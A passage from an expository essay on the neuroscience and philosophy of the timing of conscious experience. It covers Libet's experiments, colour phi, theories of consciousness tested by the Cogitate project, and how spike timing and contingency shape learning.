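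A more recent experiment also counts against a fixed half-second requirement. Caldwell, Cronin and colleagues (2019), in *Direct stimulation of somatosensory cortex results in slower reaction times*, asked four epilepsy patients to press a button as soon as they felt either a touch on the hand or stimulation of the cortex. The researchers had expected faster responses to cortical stimulation because it bypasses the nerves from the hand, but every patient responded more slowly to it. Median times were 198–313 milliseconds for touch and 254–528 for cortical stimulation that the patients reliably felt. Response times did not differ significantly between stimulation trains lasting 100 to 800 milliseconds. One patient typically responded 265 milliseconds after the start of an 800-millisecond train. These results may not contradict Libet's, because the currents were above threshold and he had also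 found that stronger currents shorten the minimum train. A button press also doesn't show when the experience occurred, because a person can start to respond before becoming aware of the stimulus.

An experience that occurs 500 milliseconds after a touch could represent the touch as occurring at 15 milliseconds. Some writers took Libet's results to mean that the mind is partly independent of the brain, or even that experiences travel back in time, but neither follows if only the represented time is early.

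Donald MacKay suggested to Libet that the patients might have felt the touch late, and felt it as late, but misjudged its time when reporting it. Libet and colleagues could not exclude this. They thought it simpler for the brain to use the early response to time the experience when it first arises, while any trace of that response is still fresh. They also pointed out that strong and weak stimuli probably take different times to reach awareness, yet stimuli that arrive together don't feel scattered in time. But a misjudgement would also explain why people report no scatter, so this point counts against MacKay's suggestion only if we can trust people's reports of how the experience felt at the time.

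### Colour phi

The same difficulty arises for a visual illusion called colour phi. *The Logic of Appearance* describes an experiment in which people saw a red spot, then a green spot a short distance away, then the red spot again. Each flash lasted about 150 milliseconds, with gaps of about 50 milliseconds between flashes. The table shows the first two flashes.

| Time in milliseconds | On the screen | What people report |
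|---|---|---|
| 0–150 | Red spot on the left | A red spot on the left |
| 150–200 | Nothing | The spot moves right and turns green about halfway |
| 200–350 | Green spot on the right | A green spot on the right |

If the apparent movement fills the gap, the spot seems to turn green at about 175 milliseconds, 25 milliseconds before any green light appears. Unless the viewer has guessed what is coming, the brain has no information yet about the new colour or the direction of movement. The green flash must therefore affect how the viewer perceives, or remembers, the time before it.

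Other illusions work similarly. In backward masking, a second stimulus stops people from reporting an earlier one. In vision, the interval between them is usually no more than about 100 milliseconds. In the cutaneous rabbit, several taps at the wrist and then several near the elbow feel like a series of hops along the arm, although nothing touched the skin in between. The taps near the elbow must have influenced where people felt the earlier ones.

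The brain might process the illusory movement in colour phi before it processes the second spot. Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, simulated a small network of simplified neurons in which two stimuli caused a third, "ghost" response, which fell between the responses to the real stimuli in both place and time. They attribute the ghost response to priming and to long-distance connections, through which a signal can reach one part of a network before another part has finished responding. A larger network produced colour phi without being trained to do so. If brains work like this, the neural order could match the reported order, and the illusion might have nothing special to do with consciousness.

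### Revised experience or revised memory?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne used such illusions to argue against the idea that experiences happen when their contents arrive at a central place in the brain. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), they call this place the Cartesian Theater. If it existed, the order in which contents arrived there would determine the order in which we experience them.

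Colour phi could then happen in two ways. In a revised experience, the brain delays the red spot until it has processed the green one, adds the movement, and only then produces the experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this Stalinesque, after show trials staged with false evidence. In a revised memory, which they call Orwellian, the person experiences a still red spot and then a still green one, but the brain at once replaces the memory with one of a moving spot. Either way, the person sincerely reports movement. The argument against the Theater needs three premises:

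1. If there is a Cartesian Theater, then there is a fact about which of the two revisions occurred.
2. No evidence could ever show which occurred.
3. If no evidence could ever show which occurred, there is no such fact.

If all three are true, there is no Cartesian Theater. The first premise is the safest, because if there were a definite finishing line, there would be a fact about whether the movement crossed it before the green spot did. But experiences could still have definite times even if there is no Theater. The neurobiologist Semir Zeki holds that activity in the parts of the visual cortex that process a feature can be enough for experiencing it. On this view, each feature could become conscious at a definite moment without everything coming together in one place.

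Neuroscience might challenge the claim that no evidence could settle the question. Researchers might find a kind of brain activity that accompanies experience in undisputed cases, then check whether it occurs for a stationary green spot before any sign of the movement. Finding it would support a revised memory. Dennett and Kinsbourne could answer that researchers still rely on reports to identify the undisputed cases. If activity at 200 milliseconds and activity at 400 milliseconds both accompany reports of a spot, the reports can't show which activity was the experience and which prepared or stored it. Researchers would need a theory of consciousness with independent support to tell them apart. The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about present evidence than as a claim about all possible evidence.

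The most disputed step is the one from missing evidence to a missing fact. Nobody may ever find out how many birds were in a certain wood on a certain day in 1400, but there was some number. A defender of Dennett and Kinsbourne can reply that experiences are different, because it is strange to say that something seemed a certain way to a person if it left no trace in anything they went on to think, say or do. Someone who believes that an experience can exist briefly without affecting later thought won't be persuaded, and colour phi can't settle that disagreement.

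Dennett and Kinsbourne's alternative is the Multiple Drafts model, in which different parts of the brain process features at different times and no single moment marks their entry into consciousness. Subjective order depends on what the processes represent. According to Arstila, Dennett and Kinsbourne compared this to a postmark, which shows when a letter was sent whatever the order of delivery, and to matching a film's soundtrack to its pictures by lining up sudden changes in each. They thought the second method was biologically more plausible. Arstila objects that lining up signals can't add a movement that was in neither of them. The lining-up could also happen before the signals reached a Theater, so it is compatible with the model Dennett and Kinsbourne rejected.

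### Colour, motion and time markers

The timing of experience is easier to measure for colour and motion. In *A direct demonstration of perceptual asynchrony in vision*, Moutoussis and Zeki (1997) showed people a pattern of squares that kept changing colour and direction of motion, and asked which colour went with which direction. People made pairing errors that suggested they perceived the colour first. Later studies estimated that colour leads by 60–100 milliseconds.

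Suppose that a pattern switches from red to green at the instant it switches from moving up to moving down. If colour reaches awareness 80 milliseconds before motion, the person will see the green pattern moving up for 80 milliseconds. To make the two changes look simultaneous, the experimenter has to reverse the motion 80 milliseconds early. On this explanation, which Arstila calls the brain-time view, people judge the order of their experiences correctly, but the timing of those experiences doesn't match the timing of events in the world.

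*Asynchronous processing in vision* (2001) supports the brain-time view without asking anyone to judge timing. After people watch motion in one direction for a while, still objects seem to drift the other way. This aftereffect can depend on colour if each colour has mostly been paired with one direction. The aftereffects in this experiment suggested that people's visual systems paired colour and direction differently from how they were paired on the screen, as would happen if the brain processed colour faster than motion.

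In *Time perception*, Johnston and Nishida (2001) criticise equating perceived time with processing time. Two neural events can happen at the same time without the brain representing them as simultaneous. Arstila describes Nishida and Johnston's alternative, in which the brain uses early neural activity to assign time markers to salient changes. Later processing can then take longer for one feature than another without affecting their apparent order.

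To explain why colour seems to lead, they distinguish two kinds of change. A viewer can detect a colour change by comparing two moments, but needs three to detect a reversal of motion, because the pattern has to move one way and then back. When the changes come quickly, reversals are hard to place in time, and people match the colour change to the wrong moment in the movement. This explanation fits the findings that the lead disappears when colour and direction change only once, and that reaction times do not show the same lead for colour.

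Arstila (2015), in *Defense of the brain time view*, replies that people may use a different part of the neural response when they press a button quickly than when they judge order carefully, so the two tasks can give different results. The brain-time view can also accept that reversals take longer to detect than simple changes, although it must then give up the claim that colour is inherently processed faster than motion. Both views then need a mechanism that compares the times of neural events, but they differ over whether it compares early activity or finished representations.

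The evidence does not clearly favour either view. The single-change result is hard to explain if colour is processed faster by a fixed amount, because colour should then lead every time. The aftereffects, however, suggest that the lead is more than an error of judgement. The toe-and-nose illusion favours the latency view, because in that case the brain seems not to correct for the longer path from the toe.

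### Windows of up to 450 milliseconds

*Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, 2019) examines how long later stimuli can continue to alter how people perceive an earlier one. Participants saw vertical lines appear one after another in two streams moving outwards from the centre. When the lower half of one line was shifted slightly to the left or right, all the lines in its stream looked shifted, although the others were straight. When two lines had such shifts, people perceived a combination and could not report them separately, however hard they tried. This happened when the two lines were up to 450 milliseconds apart, depending on the person.

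However close in time two shifts were, they combined only if they fell within the same window, which started with the first stimulus. With a window of 450 milliseconds, shifts at 0 and 300 milliseconds would combine, but shifts at 300 and 500 would not, although they are closer together. A window that slid continuously would combine the closer pair at least as easily. The windows are also hard to disrupt. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) displayed a ring during the stream of lines, and the shifts still combined.

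Herzog and co-workers take this as evidence that perception is discrete. They propose that the brain collects information without awareness for hundreds of milliseconds and then produces one percept of the whole period. This percept could represent movement and duration without lasting as long as what it represents, so the theory isn't refuted by experience feeling smooth. *Time Slices* traces the idea that consciousness is a series of separate moments back to a Buddhist school of the third century BC.

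Supporters of continuous perception think that experience unfolds over time. *An Unavoidable Mind-Set Reversal*, a review in the Gestalt tradition, denies that anyone can experience a state cut off from the surrounding flow. This objection has little force against a theory in which each percept represents a flow. *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness*, from 2025, offers a better alternative, in which processes at several timescales could shape an experience while it is under way. The study altered the flicker of a pattern that hides an image from awareness, but its results fit both this account and one in which experience is a delayed snapshot.

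The line experiments do not rule out continuous experience either. They show that the visual system combines one kind of feature over windows of time, but other features might reach awareness continuously. A person could see the lines spreading outwards throughout a window, while the shift they perceived depended on what had appeared by its end. People might also experience each shift briefly and forget it when the shifts combine, which would again be a revised memory.

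### Dating the onset of experience

In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) looked for the end of the window in brain activity. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people watching the lines. Each stream lasted 271 milliseconds, and a shift could appear at the start or about 100 or 200 milliseconds later. People named the direction of a single shift correctly about 70% of the time, but did no better than chance when there were two opposite shifts.

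The researchers then trained a computer program to distinguish the conditions from the brain recordings. The program could detect a single shift 170–240 milliseconds after the shift appeared, from activity mainly at the back of the head. It could also distinguish trials with two shifts that differed only in when the second appeared, although people could not report the shifts individually. The activity later changed to a pattern centred further forward, at about 360 milliseconds when the shift was in the first line and at about 570 milliseconds when the shift came 200 milliseconds later. Only the later pattern differed between correct and incorrect reports.

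Menétrey and colleagues interpret the change as the transition from unconscious processing of separate shifts to the combined percept, but they do not claim to have shown when the experience occurs. The later pattern resembles the P300, a brain wave that is often absent when people see something but don't have to report it, so it could reflect deciding what to answer. They also warn that activity representing a shift need not occur when the person experiences that shift.

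*Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, a review also from 2026, goes further and places the onset of experience at the P300. It relies partly on evidence that even attended stimuli can remain unreportable for up to about 450 milliseconds, and it assumes that report is a valid sign of awareness for such stimuli. But people might experience a stimulus before they can report it, or experience it and then lose it. The review's conclusion depends on the assumption that neither happens.

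Recordings from inside the skull are more precise. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, another 2026 review, finds that activity in the lower part of the temporal lobe tends to last as long as a person sees a clearly visible stimulus, while frontal activity is usually briefer. The lasting activity fits the idea that perception is continuous, but a series of short percepts could also produce it. The finding is also more about how long a stimulus stays visible than about when it first enters awareness.

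Asking people to read the time off a fast clock doesn't avoid these problems. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews experiments in which people watch a rotating pointer and say where it was when something happened. Libet later used this method to measure when people felt they had made a decision. People place loud sounds earlier than soft ones, which suggests that loud sounds reach awareness sooner. But their answers also depend on the pointer's speed, where they direct their attention and a tendency to remember moving objects as further along than they were. Even a perfectly accurate answer would only give the time when the sound seemed to happen, and the experience itself could have occurred later.

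### What content-based accounts still need from timing

Content-based accounts can allow for all these findings, but the findings are also compatible with temporal isomorphism. Gomes's delays would explain the touch experiments, a revised experience would explain colour phi, and faster processing of colour would explain the results for colour and motion. The experiments have therefore not yet shown conclusively that the time of an experience differs from the time of the neural activity behind it. The case for separating the two times rests more on the general point that a representation need not share the properties of what it represents, which shows that they can differ.

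Even if the time of an experience differs from the time of the neural activity behind it, the represented time still depends on when neurons respond. A time marker is useful only because neurons respond to an event soon after it happens. Libet's hypothesis predicts that delaying the early response to a touch by 200 milliseconds would make the touch seem later, and Nishida and Johnston's markers would shift in the same way. Timing also affects how many things a person perceives. People can report two shifted lines separately when they are 500 milliseconds apart, but at 400 milliseconds the lines can merge into one percept. Content-based accounts accept that timing has a causal role in all these cases.

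Neural timing could also have a constitutive role in experience even if represented time and neural time do not match. A mismatch would refute the claim that subjective order has to copy neural order, but an experience might still exist only if the activity behind it lasts for some minimum time, or only if the parts of that activity occur close together.

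## What timing do the main theories of consciousness require, and did the tests find it?

Most theories of consciousness make some claim about when brain activity becomes conscious and how long it must last. Some of these claims are about what an experience is, while others are only about how human neurons happen to produce one. An experiment that fails to find the predicted timing counts more against the first kind of claim than the second.

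### Broadcasting and feedback

Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. According to the 2026 review *Consciousness in the Brain*, specialised systems first process information separately and unconsciously. If attention amplifies some of it enough, a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, makes it available for speech, decisions and deliberate action. "Ignition" is the theory's term for the accompanying sudden rise in activity.

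Ignition comes late because the signal has to build up first. Researchers long treated the P3b, a form of the P300 wave, as the marker of ignition, but it may instead reflect reporting, as *Emergent flow theory* (2026) also cautions. Dehaene now thinks ignition can begin about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, and later if the stimulus is faint or the person is distracted. Workspace theory doesn't require any of these times. If a brain could broadcast information within 50 milliseconds, the theory would give no reason to deny that it was conscious.

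The activity also doesn't have to last as long as the experience. In one version of the theory, a burst of activity puts an image into the workspace, the brain then stores it without sustained activity, and a second burst replaces it when the scene changes. Someone could therefore see a picture continuously for 1.5 seconds although each burst lasted only a fraction of that time. Content-based accounts allow this kind of mismatch.

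Under recurrent processing theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, consciousness requires less of the brain. Signals from the eyes sweep forward through the visual areas in 100 milliseconds or less, which is enough for some neurons to respond selectively to faces. Lamme thinks that this sweep is unconscious and that experience begins when later areas send signals back and interact with earlier ones, which takes longer. For example, a neuron needs information from about 20 millimetres away in the visual cortex to register whether its patch of the scene belongs to a figure or the background.

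Here too the delay is mainly a consequence of the process. But Lamme has also proposed that conscious representations depend on processing that extends over space and time through feedback, without specifying how far or how long. Timing has a constitutive role if the requirement includes a minimum duration. If the feedback only has to complete its loop, a faster brain would also meet the requirement.

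### How integrated information theory selects a timescale

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole. *Integrated information theory* (2026) explains the measure of this, φₛ, as the information that a system's present state contains about its own state one step earlier and one step later, excluding what its parts would provide separately. Calculating φₛ requires a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other state in one step, so the result depends on how long a step is.

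Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, imagines stimulating half of a brain in many different ways and looking for effects in the other half. After a tenth of a millisecond there are none, because no signal has had time to arrive, so integrated information is zero. After 100 milliseconds, different stimulation has produced different effects. Waiting much longer adds nothing, because the signals have arrived and their effects have ended. Tononi therefore expected integrated information to peak between tens and hundreds of milliseconds.

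*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that one should in principle compare time steps from microseconds to minutes, and units from atoms to brain regions. In the theory, the combination with the highest φₛ is the system's grain, and only events at that grain contribute to experience.

A coarse grain can have more integrated information than a finer one, even though it ignores detail. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two units, A and B, each of which can be on or off. Each unit has a 95% chance of being on at the next step if both are on now, and a 5–6% chance otherwise. Multiplying the two units' chances gives the following table.

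| State now | Chance that both are on at the next step |
|---|---|
| Both off | 0.25% |
| One on, one off | 0.3% |
| Both on | 90% |

Whether A is on makes almost no difference unless B is on too. When both are off, φₛ for the two separate units is 0.005. If we instead treat the pair as one unit that is on only when A and B are both on, its present state predicts its next one well. φₛ then rises to 0.788, which favors the coarse description.

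Time steps can be combined in the same way. In a larger example, two groups of four units influence each other, but each group's output takes two steps to affect the other's. Treating each group as one unit and every two steps as one step gives a φₛ of 1.118, compared with at most 0.135 for any set of the original units over single steps.

For the brain, Marshall and colleagues suggest a step of about 30 milliseconds if the units are minicolumns, small columns of closely connected neurons in the cortex. They note that this is close to estimates of the shortest gap at which people stop perceiving two stimuli as simultaneous. Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, instead say the theory predicts 100–300 milliseconds. The rule for choosing a grain is exact, but nobody can apply it to a whole human brain, so the number remains a guess.

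Marshall and colleagues conclude from this rule that changing when neurons fire does not change an experience if every unit stays in the same state at the chosen grain, even if the change affects the rest of the brain. The absolute speed of brain activity has no special importance either. If everything in the brain ran a thousand times slower, the transition probabilities would be the same for steps of 30 seconds as they are now for steps of 30 milliseconds. On this theory, timing matters to an experience only through the pattern of causes and effects at one grain.

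Leung and Tsuchiya (*Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, 2022) looked for a peak in fruit flies, using an earlier version of the measure. They first simulated two signals that affected each other after 10 steps, and integrated information peaked at 10 steps. They then analysed recordings from 13 flies, two recording sites at a time, and found no peak at an intermediate timescale. As the timescale lengthened, the values kept falling with one method of changing it and kept rising with another. The ratio of waking to anaesthetised values peaked at about 5 milliseconds, but only with the first method. Because two sites are a tiny part of a fly's brain, this is only weak evidence against the theory, but it does not support the predicted peak.

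Functionalists have a similar problem, because two systems may have the same organisation at one level of detail but not at another. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a functionalist view but does not settle which level matters.

### Theories that give timing a larger role

Timing is fundamental in the temporo-spatial theory of the psychiatrist and philosopher Georg Northoff. The brain is active before any stimulus arrives, with fast rhythms nested inside slower ones, and the theory explains experience by how a stimulus interacts with this ongoing activity. Northoff and Zilio distinguish three kinds of integration. Inputs combine into a single content, such as a blue book, over 100–300 milliseconds. Contents combine with each other over roughly 300 milliseconds to 3 seconds, and with the whole stream of consciousness over longer periods. In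 their example, a sentence begins "The mouse in my office is", and its last word determines whether the listener imagines an animal or a computer device.

In Northoff and Zilio's theory, an experience needs several overlapping timescales. They contrast this with integrated information theory, where the timescale is whichever one maximises the theory's measure. Some of the supporting evidence concerns stimuli that people only sometimes notice. *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness* gives the example of a very faint sound, which people hear if it arrives at a favourable phase of the brain's ongoing activity and otherwise miss. But this shows only that the phase plays a causal role in whether people hear the sound. The phase may determine whether the sound's signal grows strong enough for broadcasting or feedback, so the other theories can accept the finding too.

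*An Unavoidable Mind-Set Reversal* objects that Northoff equates the time of brain activity with the time people experience. The two may differ in the touch and colour illusions, which is a reason for caution about equating them. The theory needs to explain why a slow rhythm should feel like a continuing stream, beyond the fact that both last a long time.

According to electromagnetic field theories, experience is a pattern in the electric and magnetic field that the brain's currents create. Synchrony matters in these theories because the fields of neighbouring neurons add up when the neurons are active together and tend to cancel when they are not. The theories require the field to exist at a given moment, but the neurons' synchrony has only a causal role, because the same field would produce the same experience if it could arise without synchronous spikes.

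In *A temporal access code to consciousness?*, Dresp-Langley (2017) makes the strongest claim about timing. In this proposal, a particular pattern of activity in time is enough to bring information into consciousness, regardless of which neurons produce it, where they are, or whether they fire in synchrony. A conscious state lasts about 300 milliseconds, which Dresp-Langley divides into 50 windows of 6 milliseconds, roughly the limit of neurons' accuracy. Each window either contains a signal or doesn't, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible patterns, or about a million billion.

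The argument for a code in time is that it is the simplest explanation of why people can consciously attend to very few things at once and tend to deal with them one after another. But a workspace that can broadcast only one thing at a time would have the same limits. The code also can't explain the whole content of an experience, because Dresp-Langley assigns spatial information to unconscious maps elsewhere in the brain. In the experiments with implants in the visual cortex, the position of a spot of light depended on which electrode was active. A direct test would produce the same pattern in different groups of neurons and check whether the same conscious state followed. Even if it did, the pattern might be part of the experience or might only have triggered it.

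### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test of these timing claims, a project called Cogitate, compared workspace theory with integrated information theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, including Dehaene and Tononi, published the plan in advance in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

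Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. They had to press a button for occasional targets, such as a particular face. The images were easy to see. Most required no response, which helped to separate seeing an image from reporting it.

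The team scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity well but is too slow to follow it from moment to moment. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field millisecond by millisecond from outside the head. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, whose recordings provided the most precise evidence about timing.

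One prediction concerned where the brain represents what a person sees, and the other two concerned timing.

| | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex is active briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears |
| Synchrony | Visual areas stay synchronised with one another throughout | Visual areas synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex, 300–500 milliseconds after the image appears |

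A computer program could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using signals from electrodes at the back of the cortex, and with about 70% accuracy using signals from prefrontal ones. It could tell which way a face was turned only from the signals at the back. Participants presumably saw which way the faces were turned, so this is a problem for the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences.

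The duration results favoured integrated information theory, which passed the agreed test, although only 25 of the 657 posterior electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. Information about whether the image was a face or an object also lasted. But of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 followed the image's duration, and most were active only at the start. Information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen and people could presumably still see which way it was facing.

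Many prefrontal electrodes responded when an image appeared, whatever its duration. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded to both its appearance and its disappearance as workspace theory predicts. A search with looser criteria found one that did, but it responded after about 150 milliseconds, earlier than predicted. The pattern did show up at 10 electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. Ferrante and colleagues consider this result the most serious challenge to the theory, because the change from a picture to a blank screen should have updated the workspace.

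The agreed measure of synchrony supported neither theory. It compared the phases of rhythms in different brain areas, or how far each rhythm was through its cycle. Visual areas synchronised, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at 2–25 hertz, not in the predicted gamma band. Most of this synchrony arose because the areas responded to the same image at the same time, which can make them look synchronised even if they don't interact.

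The researchers then used an unplanned measure to test whether the strength of activity in two areas rose and fell together. After removing the direct response to the image, they found a brief gamma-band connection between visual and prefrontal areas in the window that workspace theory predicted. The connections among visual areas were again brief, contrary to integrated information theory. The link between visual and prefrontal areas is some evidence for workspace theory, but weaker evidence than success on the agreed measure would have been. The team also had only 12 electrodes in the first two visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so it was more likely to miss the connections that integrated information theory predicted.

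### How the two camps replied

Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly replied that the results supported their theory on location and duration. They blamed the missing synchrony mainly on the shortage of electrodes. They also suggested that the relevant rhythm might be slower than gamma, or that small eye movements had shifted the image onto different neurons after half a second. The shortage of electrodes is a real limitation, but slower rhythms would help the theory less, because the synchrony at those frequencies was also brief, and the theory had predicted that it would last.

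Dehaene emphasised the prefrontal response when images appeared, which occurred even when they were irrelevant to the task. He suggested that the second response, expected when images disappeared, was missing because participants may have seen each image briefly and then thought about something else, so they never became conscious of its disappearance. Lasting activity in visual areas would not show that they were still conscious of the image, since visual neurons also respond selectively under anaesthesia. This explanation is plausible for people watching hundreds of images. But both camps had agreed to assume that participants would experience each image for its whole duration, and participants were not asked when they stopped noticing it.

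Another reply from the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, points out that every image was clearly visible, so the experiment could not test the theory's central claim about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. It also counts the response to an image's appearance as a success, using a predicted window of 200–800 milliseconds, which is much wider than the 300–500 milliseconds in the agreed test.

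*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up experiments that will record from individual neurons in macaques and mice. The experiments will also disrupt the prefrontal cortex to see whether areas further back still represent the stimulus. Workspace theory now predicts a burst when an animal becomes conscious of a stimulus, followed by active maintenance for as long as the animal remains conscious of it. The theory no longer directly predicts a burst when the stimulus ends, because that burst should occur only if the animal notices the ending.

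Active maintenance is a substantial change from silent storage, and it fits the human results less well. In Cogitate, information about the images was detectable in the prefrontal cortex for only 200–400 milliseconds. Workspace theorists must therefore hold that people soon stopped being conscious of the images, or that the electrodes missed the continuing activity. Dehaene thinks that prefrontal neurons that respond to different stimuli are mixed together, so large electrodes blur their signals. Recordings from individual neurons could test this. But the protocol's timing test requires only responses at the start of a stimulus, so a failure to find lasting activity would not count as a failure of the theory.

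### What does a failed prediction refute?

Ferrante and colleagues distinguish a theory's mathematical or computational core from its proposal about how the brain carries it out. Their experiment tested the second. The prediction that the prefrontal cortex would respond when an image disappeared relied on at least four assumptions:

1. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it.
2. The prefrontal cortex is essential to the broadcast.
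3. Participants were conscious of the image disappearing.
4. The electrodes could detect the response.

If the response is missing, at least one of these claims is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. Only the first is the functional core of workspace theory, so a functionalist could give up the second and look for the broadcast in other areas, or at another time, without changing their view of what consciousness is.

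The same is true of integrated information theory. Its core concerns causes and effects, and no one measured φₛ in the experiment. Its supporters predicted synchrony because they expected neurons with overlapping causes and effects to fire together. If that expectation is wrong, neurons could form an integrated system without synchrony. The theory's correct prediction about duration is equally indirect evidence for it. Some versions of recurrent processing theory also predict lasting activity in visual areas, and Dehaene can accept that activity as unconscious processing.

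A theory that changes its neural details after every failure eventually predicts very little. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos held that such changes are worthwhile when they lead to new predictions that succeed, and Ferrante and colleagues drew on his approach when they declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the measurements are the bigger problem, because several theories can make the same prediction about the same brain area. Even a clear result may then not distinguish between them.

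Theories that treat timing as part of what an experience is are harder to adjust, because a clear case of the experience without the timing would refute them. Cogitate did not test Dresp-Langley's code or Northoff's nested timescales, and the two theories it did test can both hold without the timing they predicted.

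## Does learning need events to be close together in time?

Brains learn partly by changing the strength of their synapses, and the timing of spikes affects whether a synapse gets stronger or weaker. Timing therefore helps build the circuits behind experience, whether or not experience also depends on the timing of their current activity. Researchers have also used one kind of learning, in which a gap separates a signal from its outcome, to look for consciousness in patients who can't communicate.

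### Milliseconds at the synapse

In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection from the first to the second gets stronger. The first neuron has to fire before the second to help make it fire. The popular summary, "cells that fire together wire together", leaves out this order.

Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo tested the effect of order in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons* (1998). They repeatedly made pairs of connected rat neurons fire with a fixed interval between the two spikes. The synapse became stronger if the sending neuron fired shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if it fired shortly after. This is called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. *A framework for plasticity implementation on the SpiNNaker neural architecture* gives the standard rule, which has one exponential curve for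 each order. If Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike, the change in strength is

A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sending neuron fires first, and

−A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋) if the receiving neuron fires first.

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and the time constants τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the interval grows. Fits to Bi and Poo's measurements give largest changes of about 78% and 27%, and time constants of about 17 and 34 milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, a series of pairings strengthens the synapse by 78 × e^(−10/17), or 43%. Reversing the order weakens it by 27 × e^(−10/34), or 20%.

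| Interval between spikes | Sending neuron first | Receiving neuron first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | +43% | −20% |
| 50 milliseconds | +4% | −6% |
| 100 milliseconds | +0.2% | −1.4% |

Intact tissue often, but not always, follows the same pattern. In slices of rat cortex, *Endocannabinoid-LTP Mediated by CB1 and TRPV1 Receptors Encodes for Limited Occurrences* found that 100 pairings, each with the two neurons active 17 milliseconds apart, strengthened synapses in one order and weakened them in the other. *Environmental enrichment shapes striatal spike-timing-dependent plasticity in vivo* describes recordings from the striatum, a deep brain region important for learning from rewards. When the receiving neuron fired up to 30 milliseconds before the sending one, the synapse weakened in five experiments, strengthened in five and did not change in four. It tended to strengthen if the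 receiving neuron had fired more than one spike. The opposite order never strengthened the synapse, although the rule predicts that it should.

Firing rates matter too. *Synaptic Plasticity and Connectivity Requirements to Produce Stimulus-Pair Specific Responses* uses a more complex rule in which extra spikes just before a pairing increase its effect. The simple rule is therefore best treated as describing some synapses under some conditions.

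### Bridging gaps of seconds

A learning rule that only links events within a tenth of a second of each other can't by itself connect a sound with food that arrives two seconds later. One solution is an eligibility trace, a temporary change at a recently active synapse that makes it eligible for strengthening. If a signal such as a burst of dopamine arrives before the trace disappears, it produces a lasting change in the synapse. With a time constant of 1 second, 37% of the trace would remain after 1 second, 14% after 2 and less than 1% after 5.

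In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (2014), Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues studied dendritic spines in the mouse striatum. These are the tiny bumps on a neuron where most excitatory synapses sit, and they grow when the synapse gets stronger. Dopamine made the spines grow only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the synapse had been active.

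The hippocampus, a region essential for memory, has another way of linking events separated in time. Many of its neurons fire when an animal is in a particular place. In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (2017), Bittner, Milstein and colleagues showed that a neuron could learn to fire at a particular place in a single trial. A long-lasting rise in the neuron's voltage, called a plateau potential, strengthened inputs that arrived seconds before or after it. Those inputs had not helped to cause the plateau, so this kind of learning does not follow Hebb's rule.

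In both cases the two events can be seconds apart, but the earlier activity must leave a trace that lasts until the dopamine or the plateau arrives and acts on it.

### Closeness or information?

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns to respond to a signal, such as a tone, that comes before something important, such as food or a shock. A longer delay between the two usually slows learning, and psychologists long regarded closeness in time, or temporal contiguity, as the main requirement for learning.

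Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of shock in the presence and absence of CS*, showed that closeness in time is not enough for learning. Rats heard tones lasting two minutes. One group received shocks only during the tones, while another was equally likely to receive them with or without the tone. Both groups received about one shock every four minutes during the tones, so they experienced tone and shock together equally often, but only the first group came to fear the tone.

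The groups differed in contingency, which is how much the tone changed the chance of a shock. In both groups, a two-minute tone had about a 40% chance of containing at least one shock. In two minutes without a tone, the chance was zero for the first group and about 40% for the second, so the tone gave the second group no information about shocks.

In 1972, Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this result with a model in which learning still depended on events being close together in time. In their model, an animal learns only when an outcome differs from what it expected, and all the signals present contribute to the expectation. The second group had come to expect shocks from the chamber itself, so a shock during the tone surprised them little and added little to their fear of the tone.

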